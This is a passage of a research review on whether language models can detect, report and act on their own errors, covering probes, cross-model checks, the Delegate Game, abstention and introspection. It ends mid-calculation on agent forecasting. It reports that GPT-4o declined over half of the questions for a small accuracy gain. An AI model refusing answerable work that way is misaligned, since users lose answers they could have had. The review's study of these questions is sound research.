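General difficulty is easiest to see in very obscure facts. Aijaz and colleagues tested five models on such facts about Arab culture and found that between 76% and 99% of the facts unknown to one model were also unknown to another.

This precision is high largely because most facts were unknown to every model. Flagging every fact in the collection would give a precision of 67% to 93%. Using another model's list raised that by 4 to 22 percentage points.

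High precision can also hide many false alarms. Suppose a model does not know 800 out of 1,000 facts, and another model's list contains 850 facts, including 750 of those 800. The list is right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for flagging everything, and it includes 94% of the facts the first model does not know. But it also contains 100 of the 200 facts that the first model knows, so a system that declined every question on the list would decline half of the questions that model could answer.

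A larger model from the same family gives a more reliable warning that a smaller model lacks a fact. Of the facts missing from the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, 98% were also missing from the 12-billion-parameter version. The larger version had about twice as many facts in Arabic (12.9% compared with 6.5%), so a list of the facts it lacks would still miss many that only the smaller version lacks.

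Two of the models reasoned for about twice as long about facts they did not know as about facts they knew. Gemma-4-12B wrote an average of 1,062 tokens of reasoning for unknown facts in Arabic and 561 for known ones, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote 412 and 210. A Qwen model showed no difference. The extra length suggests that the first two models responded in some way to the missing fact, but it rarely helped. In every model tested, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens for unknown facts came before a wrong answer, compared with 6% to 18% for known facts. The figure for unknown facts was bound to be high, since a fact counted as unknown only if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right.

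More reasoning did little to fill the gaps in the model's knowledge. On a sample of about 150,000 facts, raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high made it write about 20 times as many tokens, but the share of Arabic facts it knew rose only from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English, going from medium to high slightly lowered the share.

### When a second model is enough

A second model can also check an answer the first has already written. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, and measured its perplexity on that answer. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability. The method needs no labeled answers and no training.

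On MMLU, a second model's perplexity detected the first model's errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. A second model of similar size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one, probably because different families make different confident errors on these multiple-choice questions.

On trivia, the second model's strength mattered more. The average AUROC was 0.78 when the second model was much more accurate than the first and 0.59 when it was only slightly more accurate. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-7B checked answers from Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate. Qwen's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. They did not test a second model less accurate than the first.

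For mathematics, having the second model solve the problem itself worked much better. On GSM8K, disagreement between the two final answers detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.623 for perplexity. Solving the problem again takes more computation, and the second models in this comparison were all more accurate than the first.

One model can't catch another's mistake if it makes the same mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models may make fewer errors but be less able to catch one another's.

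Adding more models does not necessarily solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

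Whether a second model is enough depends on the type of question. For mathematics, a stronger model that solves the problem independently is a good check, and no evidence so far shows that the first model's hidden states at the end of the question add private information. For multiple-choice questions, a model from another family can catch many confident errors, though not the ones it shares. For recalling facts, the second model needs to know things that the first does not. Without such a model, the first model's uncertainty may be a better guide, and its hidden states may add a little information about facts that some models know and others don't.

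## What a trained detector follows on unfamiliar questions

A developer can train an error detector only on questions whose answers someone has marked. Yet the detector is most useful in subjects where few answers have been marked, because elsewhere the developer can measure how often the model is right. The detector therefore has to work on questions unlike its training examples. Correctness probes often fail at this. For example, the probe trained on trivia did no better than chance on mathematical word problems. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes worked reasonably well on new question sets from the domain they were trained on, especially in mathematics, but not consistently on other domains.

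A detector's score for an unfamiliar question may still be informative, as when the version of P(IK) trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well. A developer needs to know what such scores reflect to decide how far to trust them. Correct answers also tend to be ones that the model gives consistently and would stand by, so researchers have to look for questions where answers have some of these properties but not others.

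### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. Nine of the models have 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the tenth, Microsoft's phi-4, has 14 billion (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*).

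The researchers used five question sets: academic questions with 4 or 10 options (MMLU-Pro), medical questions with 4 options (MedMCQA), and arithmetic questions with 4 or 10 options. One arithmetic question is 48,213 × 87, with four seven-digit options that differ only in some of the middle digits. The models had to choose an option immediately, without written working.

The researchers used about 90% of each set for training and the rest for testing, and no subject appeared in both parts. The academic test questions covered computer science, history and philosophy, and the medical ones covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions. The arithmetic test questions were multiplications by a single digit, which were much closer to their training questions, such as multiplications by larger numbers and additions of a single digit. They chose the test subjects so that the models were about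 as accurate on them as on the training subjects.

They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then copied the model, attached a linear probe to the copy's last layer, and trained the probe and some small added weights together until the probe's output matched the original model's accuracy. The copy could no longer answer questions and only predicted the original's accuracy on them.

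When the researchers asked the original models to state their chance of being right as a percentage, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy on the subjects used for testing was 0.73. The correlation rose for every model and every question set. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the first figure comes from a written percentage and the second from a probe. Some of the useful information may already have been in the hidden states before training.

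### Accuracy and consistency

A correlation of 0.73 does not show that the models learned to recognise their errors. They could have learned to estimate how strongly they favour one option, whether or not it is correct. Yax and colleagues measured this output consistency with a formula based on entropy:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ p log p

Here M is the number of options and p is the probability the model gives each one. Entropy is highest, at log M, when all the options are equally likely, so consistency ranges from 0 in that case to 1 when the model is completely certain.

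Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. The entropy is −(0.97 × ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 × ln 0.01), or 0.168, and ln 4 is 1.386. The consistency is therefore 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88, and the accuracy is 0.01.

| Probability of correct option | Probabilities of other options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
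| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Consistency is high when accuracy is very high or very low, and low in between. If a detector follows consistency, a plot of its confidence against accuracy should be U-shaped. Yax and colleagues found this shape when they tested Qwen3.5-9B on the unfamiliar medical subjects. The trained confidence was close to the true accuracy on questions the model reliably got right, but far too high on many it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the true accuracy was often lower. The confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

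On the arithmetic questions, the same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The other models mostly showed the same contrast. Confidence correlated more strongly with consistency on the academic and medical sets, by an average of 0.12, and more strongly with accuracy on the arithmetic sets, by an average of 0.27.

### Near and far from the training questions

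Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five sets to check whether accuracy was simply easier to predict in arithmetic. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on academic and medical ones. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on every set, including arithmetic. A model therefore had to be trained on similar questions to follow accuracy.

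The researchers also measured similarity for each question, using embeddings from a separate model. The distance between two questions was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it was zero for embeddings pointing in the same direction. For each test question, the researchers averaged the distances to the 100 nearest training questions. They then calculated which quantity the trained confidence was closer to:

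difference = |accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

A positive value means confidence was closer to consistency. The difference grew with distance from the training questions (correlation of 0.49 across 38,581 test questions, each compared with all five training sets).

This correlation means that distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The measure is also flawed when a model is undecided. If the model gives 25% to each of four options, its accuracy is 0.25 and its consistency is 0. A confidence of 0.25 then counts as following accuracy, although a detector that responded only to consistency could learn to give 0.25 too. The tests across question sets are better evidence because they compare correlations, which do not require the two quantities to share a scale.

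The order of learning also suggests that consistency is easier to generalise than accuracy. On academic and medical questions, the models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training. With more training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on questions from the test subjects. The models had apparently memorised which training questions they got wrong without learning to recognise errors in general.

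### Moving the probe to the middle

The last layer's output directly determines the probabilities of the options, so a probe at that layer might follow consistency just because it is easy to read there. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the layers. They doubled the number of added weights in each layer to keep the total number of trainable weights the same.

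The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On academic and medical questions, confidence still correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.13 compared with 0.12 before. On arithmetic, confidence had correlated more strongly with accuracy by 0.27, but this gap shrank to 0.02. Distance from the training questions also no longer mattered much, with a correlation of 0.07.

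The probe could therefore follow consistency without the final layers, but it seemed to need them to follow accuracy. Because training also changed the layers below the probe, the result does not show that the unmodified model already contains a readable estimate of its consistency halfway through its layers.

Yax and colleagues call following consistency first-person metacognition, because the model uses information about its own state. They call following accuracy third-person metacognition, because the model learns from its record of right and wrong answers, as an outside observer could. That record can help predict errors on similar questions, but it is little help with questions on a different subject.

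They argue that consistency may be the best internal estimate of accuracy, because a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They cite a similar finding that people's confidence in what they perceive follows the consistency of their judgements more closely than the accuracy.

This argument fits the false associations that resembled correct recall in the study by Cheang and colleagues, but other confident errors seem to be detectable. Wang's probe detected some of them in financial calculations. On common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on marked answers succeeded where probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed. In a familiar subject, a detector can therefore learn something beyond consistency from marked answers. Getting it to use that information in an unfamiliar subject is difficult.

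### Separating correctness from the model's own judgement

A model can also judge an answer after giving it. Models usually endorse their right answers more often than their wrong ones, so a probe trained to detect correct answers might instead detect answers that the model would endorse. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

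The models answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. If it gave both right and wrong answers, Lu selected one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 70% for both answers. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of each answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

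This produced four groups:

- A: right answers that the model endorsed;
- B: right answers that it rejected;
- C: wrong answers that it endorsed;
- D: wrong answers that it rejected.

Lu averaged the hidden states in each group and used the four averages to calculate two directions:

judgement direction = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

The judgement direction comes from comparing endorsed answers with rejected ones, separately among right answers and among wrong ones. The correctness direction comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones, separately among endorsed answers and among rejected ones.

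A simple model of the hidden state shows why this should separate the two properties. Let o be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Apart from random variation, suppose the hidden state is

x = o·u + s·v + o·s·w

where u is the effect of correctness, v is the effect of judgement, and w is an effect of the combination. Then μ_A − μ_B = 2v + 2w and μ_C − μ_D = 2v − 2w. Adding these and dividing by 2 gives 2v, so the judgement direction contains only the effect of judgement. The same calculation gives 2u for the correctness direction.

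Comparing only groups A and D, where correctness and judgement agree, gives μ_A − μ_D = 2u + 2v, which mixes the two effects. For example, let u = (1, 0), v = (0, 2) and w = (0, 0). The mixed direction is then (2, 4), and the groups score as follows:

| Group | Average hidden state | Score along mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| A: right, endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 |
| B: right, rejected | (1, −2) | −6 |
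| C: wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 |

This direction easily separates A from D, so it would look like a good correctness probe whenever the model's judgement is right. But it scores the wrong answers in C above the right answers in B, and a direction that followed correctness would do the opposite. Comparing B with C can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

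### Which direction transfers

Lu first tested an ordinary correctness direction, the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, which used no information about the model's judgements. When Lu fitted it in one domain and tested it in the other, it still tended to score wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. The AUROC for this reversed ranking was between 0.567 and 0.874 in the eight tests.

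The next table shows how well the two separate directions transferred. Each AUROC is an average over the middle and later layers and is calculated from only the answers in groups B and C.

| Model | Judgement, mathematics to films | Judgement, films to mathematics | Correctness, mathematics to films | Correctness, films to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
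| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction predicted the model's judgement in every test, while the correctness direction always did worse than chance at predicting correctness. In these two groups, the model rejects every right answer and endorses every wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.222 for correctness is the same as 0.778 for judgement. The supposed correctness direction was therefore mostly tracking judgement too.

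The change of domain cannot be the whole explanation, because Lu also fitted the directions on some questions and tested them on others from the same domain. The judgement direction again scored above chance in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.649 to 0.915. The correctness direction scored above chance only for Llama on mathematics, at 0.693, and ranged from 0.219 to 0.483 in the other seven cases.

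Lu analysed all four groups together, comparing answers to the same question. After transfer, the correctness direction still gave right answers higher scores on average when Lu accounted for the model's judgement, but the effect of judgement was about two to four times as large. This could happen if the directions for correctness and judgement overlap and judgement causes larger differences in the hidden states. Correctness would then determine the ranking only among answers that the model judged the same way.

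The difference between the two directions remained when Lu adjusted for the length and probability of the answers. It also appeared on MMLU and TruthfulQA without refitting. There, the judgement direction had AUROCs of 0.544 to 0.823, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all 16 tests.

The judgement direction could still have reflected a habit of saying "yes", so Lu asked for the judgements on MMLU and TruthfulQA again using the letters X and Y, and swapped their meanings to cancel out any preference for one letter. The judgement direction still did better in every comparison, although for two models the MMLU results relied on only 13 and 4 right answers that the models had rejected.

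### How the two results fit together

Both studies suggest that a detector mainly carries over to a new subject information about how the model judges its answer, but they cover different errors. In the experiment by Yax and colleagues, a confident error is a wrong option that the model would choose nearly every time. Lu excluded any question that a model got wrong in all eight attempts, so the wrong answers that the model endorsed come from questions on which its answers varied. A model can therefore endorse a wrong answer even when its answers to the question vary, so its judgement is not just another measure of output consistency.

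A detector that follows consistency can still be useful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in an unfamiliar subject. It is consistent on 60 and gets 45 of those right, and it is undecided on the other 40 and gets 15 right. A detector that flags the undecided cases will catch 25 of the 40 errors. If the model has absorbed many misconceptions about the subject, more of its errors will be consistent and the detector will miss a larger share. The detector's scores won't show this, so the developer can find out only by grading some answers.

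A trained detector that follows consistency may add little on multiple-choice questions, because a developer can calculate consistency directly from the option probabilities. It would be more useful on open questions, where measuring consistency usually requires many samples.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, deliberately trained models this way. They sampled several answers to each question, measured the share that agreed with the most common one, and converted that share into the accuracy usually associated with it. They then trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state that accuracy as their confidence. For GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose by an average of 0.17 on new questions from the training domains. Both models improved less in domains such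 as medicine and law. Right and wrong answers that a model gives equally often get the same target, so this training gives the model little chance to learn the difference.

### Limits of the evidence

Lu's results do not show how often correctness and judgement conflict in ordinary use. Only 362 to 2,370 of the 5,549 mathematics questions produced a usable pair, depending on the model. Half the selected answers were correct by design, but Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its mathematics answers and Llama rejected 78% of its film answers. The judgements may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to approve or reject answers. Lu tested directions calculated from averages, so a more flexible probe, or one trained specifically on conflicts, might detect correctness better.

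Yax and colleagues tested only factual and arithmetic multiple-choice questions, without written reasoning, on small models compressed to save memory. Neither study shows whether larger models or less artificial tasks would give different results.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) provides some evidence from programming. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then judged, without running them, whether they were correct. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a program would pass its tests and another to predict whether the model's verdict on the program was right. They trained both on competition problems and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries.

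| Model and target | Probe, competition problems | Probe, practical tasks | Model's own probability, practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, program | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| gpt-oss-20b, program | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, verdict | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| gpt-oss-20b, verdict | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.598 |

The figures are AUROCs. The last column uses the probability that the model gave to "yes" or to its verdict, a method that requires no marked answers. On the practical tasks, the probes for verdicts did slightly worse than guessing. The probes for programs kept some of their predictive value, but only Qwen's did as well as the model's own probability.

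Much of what the program probes detected was problem difficulty. For Qwen, a probe given only the problem did as well as one also given the program (0.891 against 0.886) when tested in the programming languages used for training. When the researchers changed the programming language and compared programs written for the same problem, no method had an AUROC above about 0.64. A signal of general difficulty can therefore also carry over to new tasks, at least within programming, but it helps little in choosing between two attempts at the same problem.

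Campos and colleagues had more success with a probe restricted to six directions that control the model's verdict. When the programming language changed, this probe predicted the correctness of Qwen's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe. The restriction did not help for gpt-oss, or when the type of task changed.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would later keep an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran had not trained them to predict their accuracy, however, so the result does not show what a trained detector would follow in models of that size.

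Lu did not change the hidden states, but *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports an experiment that did. It used LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers fitted a correctness probe to mathematics problems and shifted the hidden states along the probe's direction. This changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answers but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The probe also added little on school science questions, while a probe fitted to those questions added about five times as much.

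These experiments don't rule out a detector that catches confident errors across subjects. Training on more subjects might help, as it did for P(IK), although Yax and colleagues already used academic training questions from eleven subjects. A more direct test would be to train a detector on right and wrong answers given with equal confidence in many subjects, then test it on similar pairs from a subject left out of training. Consistency could not separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so if the detector did well, some other sign of error would have carried over to the new subject.

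## Whether models can report and act on their uncertainty

A developer can read a probe or compare samples, but most users see only what a chatbot writes and does. Its behavior can warn them of a likely error only if the model's hidden states contain a signal of that error. The signal must also affect what the model reports, such as its stated confidence, or what it does, such as declining a question or passing it to someone else.

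Each of these can occur without the others. A model that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer reports uncertainty but doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Another might decline exactly the questions it would get wrong, yet reply "90%" whenever someone asks how sure it is. A model may also have a clear signal of its uncertainty but rarely act on it, as Llama-3.1-8B did with English questions about obscure Arab facts.

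### Doubt in models trained only on text

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, asked whether models learn to express doubt from ordinary text alone. They trained a model with 318 million parameters on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early twentieth century. They then wrote 92 prompts of each of three types:

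- real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi;
- invented events, such as an emperor ordering a campaign against the Arab Empire;
- real events with an invented detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

The model's average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixtures. The researchers ran a similar test on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models from the company rinna, all trained by others. Perplexity was higher for invented history in all the English models and in the largest Japanese one. The two smaller Japanese models showed no significant difference.

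To see whether the models expressed this difference, the researchers sampled answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions and counted phrases such as "I don't know" and "perhaps".

| Models | Doubt on familiar questions | Doubt on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| English (four models) | 2.7–5.7% | 3.7–4.7% |
| Japanese (three models) | 0–0.7% | 0–0.7% |

No model expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions than familiar ones. The largest GPT-2 model continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". The Chinese model expressed more doubt about familiar questions, probably because officials in the classical works it was trained on often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. Similarly, a model could hedge about the archduke's wrong turn because historians write cautiously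 about events that never happened.

The perplexity results don't show that the models can tell true statements from false ones. The phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi appears 40 times in the Chinese training text, while the phrase about a campaign against the Arab Empire never appears, so familiar wording could explain part of the gap in perplexity. The researchers also measured perplexity and doubt on different prompts, and the Japanese models answered only ten questions each.

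Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training to say "I don't know". They tested eight small models trained only to continue text, like the Pythia models that gave specific birthplaces for invented people. They did not test any model with the explicit training, so their experiment shows only that pretraining was not enough for these eight.

### Stated confidence

Chatbots have had further training and will usually state a confidence when asked. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say "yes" or "no" to whether they could answer each question before they tried. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

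The researchers tested whether differences in confidence between two models matched differences in their success. If model A outputs "yes" to show confidence and model B outputs "no", the difference matches when A gets the question right and B gets it wrong. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. On general knowledge questions, the average tau over all pairs of models was 0.037.

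Even a positive value does not necessarily reflect self-knowledge. Suppose one model always says "no" and is always wrong, while another always says "yes" and is usually right. Across the two models, confidence would match success well, even though neither had assessed any question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except a set of competition mathematics problems.

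On that benchmark, the reasoning models had often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, so their "yes" was based on the result of an attempt. The relationship was significant only in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, with a median tau of 0.129. Such a check can help a user, but it takes about as much computation as answering the question.

On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions seemed difficult and differed mainly in how readily they said "yes". The average verdict of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than 20 of that model's own verdicts. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for its own verdicts. For GPT-4o, it was 0.751 and 0.731. Averaging over many models also removes noise, which may explain part of this advantage, so the comparison between pairs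 is better evidence that the models lack private knowledge of their own ability.

A yes-or-no answer may hide some of what a model could report, because a model can answer "yes" whether it is 60% or 95% sure. The models' explanations contained more information. A simple classifier that used features of the question and counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the explanation beat the model's own verdicts on three of the six benchmarks. However, the classifier had learned from marked answers which features went with errors.

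### The Delegate Game

A model has read countless human descriptions of doubt and can imitate them. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested whether models act on their uncertainty without asking them to describe it. His Delegate Game resembles experiments in which animals can skip a test they are unsure about:

1. The model answers a set of difficult questions. Ackerman records which answers are right and, where possible, the probability of each option.
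2. The model sees a record of how a teammate did on other questions from the same collection.
3. For each question in the game, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right as possible.
4. Ackerman compares these choices with the results from the first step.

A model could do well simply by passing on questions that look hard. To account for this, Ackerman controlled for topic, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, for science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after removing what these cues predict.

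Across 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 and four question sets, the partial correlation between answering a question in the game and having answered it correctly before was at most 0.3. The correlation with the entropy of the earlier answer reached nearly 0.5. Entropy is a fairer test of whether a model uses its confidence, because that confidence may be a poor guide to correctness. The probability of the top answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Squaring the highest correlations suggests that earlier correctness explained at most 9% of the remaining variation in choices, and entropy less than 25%.

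Newer models generally did better, but the models' choices about whether to answer or pass rarely helped the team. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above both its own and the teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves. Several models passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on these. When models answered, they changed their earlier answer nearly 30% of the time.

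In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, eight of 11 models used delegation to improve their accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. This seemed to be the opposite of the pattern in people, who often feel that they can tell at once whether they know a fact but may need to work on a reasoning problem before they can tell whether they can solve it.

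The two sets also differed in format, so the researchers created a multiple-choice version of the factual questions and a short-answer version of the science questions. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when they were given the options, and many did worse on the science questions without them. Most of the original gap came from models passing too often or too rarely, or changing correct answers to wrong ones. The sets differed much less when the researchers instead measured how closely a model's choice to answer or pass matched whether it had earlier answered correctly. Ackerman's paper, which covers more models, reports no significant difference by question type or format.

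Ackerman did not control for how often other models got each question right, so a sense of what is difficult for models in general could explain some of the correlations, especially given Moran and Whiting's results. The game shows that many models act on information related to their uncertainty, but it does not show that this information is private to each model.

In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them the answer, and asked them to choose again. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Several models changed their answers more often than when he told them that the first answer had been lost in transmission. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both question sets, and random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise could not explain the pattern of their changes. But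 even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

### Declining to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests more directly whether internal confidence affects abstention. When GPT-4o had to answer every multiple-choice question, it got 63.7% right. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

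This is a small improvement for so many refusals. GPT-4o's token probabilities, measured when it could not decline, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve with the same spread, answering only the 43.4% of questions on which the model was most confident would have given an accuracy of about 94%. The model therefore used its confidence inefficiently when choosing which questions to decline. The prompt may have contributed by warning about questions with no correct option, although every question had one.

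To test cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its average hidden states on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Each push was at most about 6% of the length of the hidden state, far smaller than those used on the name-recognition latents in Gemma 2.

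However, the researchers defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining. The direction may therefore partly represent the model's inclination to decline, which would make its effect on abstention less surprising. The experiment shows that a small change in the hidden states can control whether the model answers, but it does not fully separate confidence in an answer from willingness to give one.

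The researchers also asked four models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings helped predict when the models would abstain, even after controlling for token probabilities, but they were worse than token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers. Stated confidence therefore appears to reflect something that affects the models' decisions.

### What would count as introspection

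A model might use a signal of its uncertainty without observing that signal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which requires the model's report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could infer from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which requires the model to form a representation, such as "my answer was a guess", about another of its representations.

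A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its hidden states, but nobody would say it observes them. Similarly, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state vector became unusually long. Its reports could be accurate even if nothing in the program represented those states as its own.

Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had trained a probe to detect ethical violations in short sentences. Ji-An's team sorted sentences into two groups by the probe's score, showed a model examples labeled by group and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which the team took as evidence that it could monitor its hidden states. But a model could also do well by noticing that one group described unethical acts.

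To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still gave each sentence a definite score, but the score no longer matched the sentence's meaning. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell to about the level of always choosing the more common label. An arbitrary score might be hard to learn from a few examples even for a model with some access to its states, so the failure does not prove that the models lack such access.

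Another version of the experiment took its labels from the main patterns of variation in the hidden states, without a trained probe. A classifier given only the initial token embeddings, which come before the model processes the sentence, predicted these labels at least as well as the model did.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had added a direction for a concept to Claude models' hidden states and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". Sometimes they did. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without adding anything to its hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. They may have detected only that something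 was unusual.

These results weaken the claim that models can monitor their own hidden states. They do not affect the finding that probes can predict errors, since a probe is separate from the model. They also do not contradict the evidence that confidence affects abstention, because a signal can influence a decision without the model forming any representation of that signal. Singh and colleagues did not test the Delegate Game. The game's statistical controls only partly address the first condition, and its results do not address the second. A model could succeed in the game if weak support for every answer made it more likely to pass.

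In a larger test, Ferrara (2026, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*) altered parts of the computation in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their reports distinguished real changes from sham ones at about chance level (AUROC 0.5007). Yet a linear probe detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had adjusted the strength of the changes. A model he had trained to report such changes identified nearly all of them, including kinds absent from its training.

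Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, whether or not its computation had been artificially changed, but it stated lower confidence when it had been (AUROC 0.647). A yes-or-no question can therefore miss information that a graded one reveals. Because these experiments used artificial changes, they don't show how well a model can report ordinary uncertainty about a fact.

### Forecasting success on a task

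Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running commands and editing files. An agent that could predict failure could ask for help before wasting hours or damaging something. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks.

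Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and to rank tasks better, but the researchers found no such trend for Llama or GPT models. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning so that the models could not solve the tasks before forecasting their success.

To see how these forecasts affect decisions, the researchers offered models a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure, so with a probability of success p, the expected profit was:

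p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

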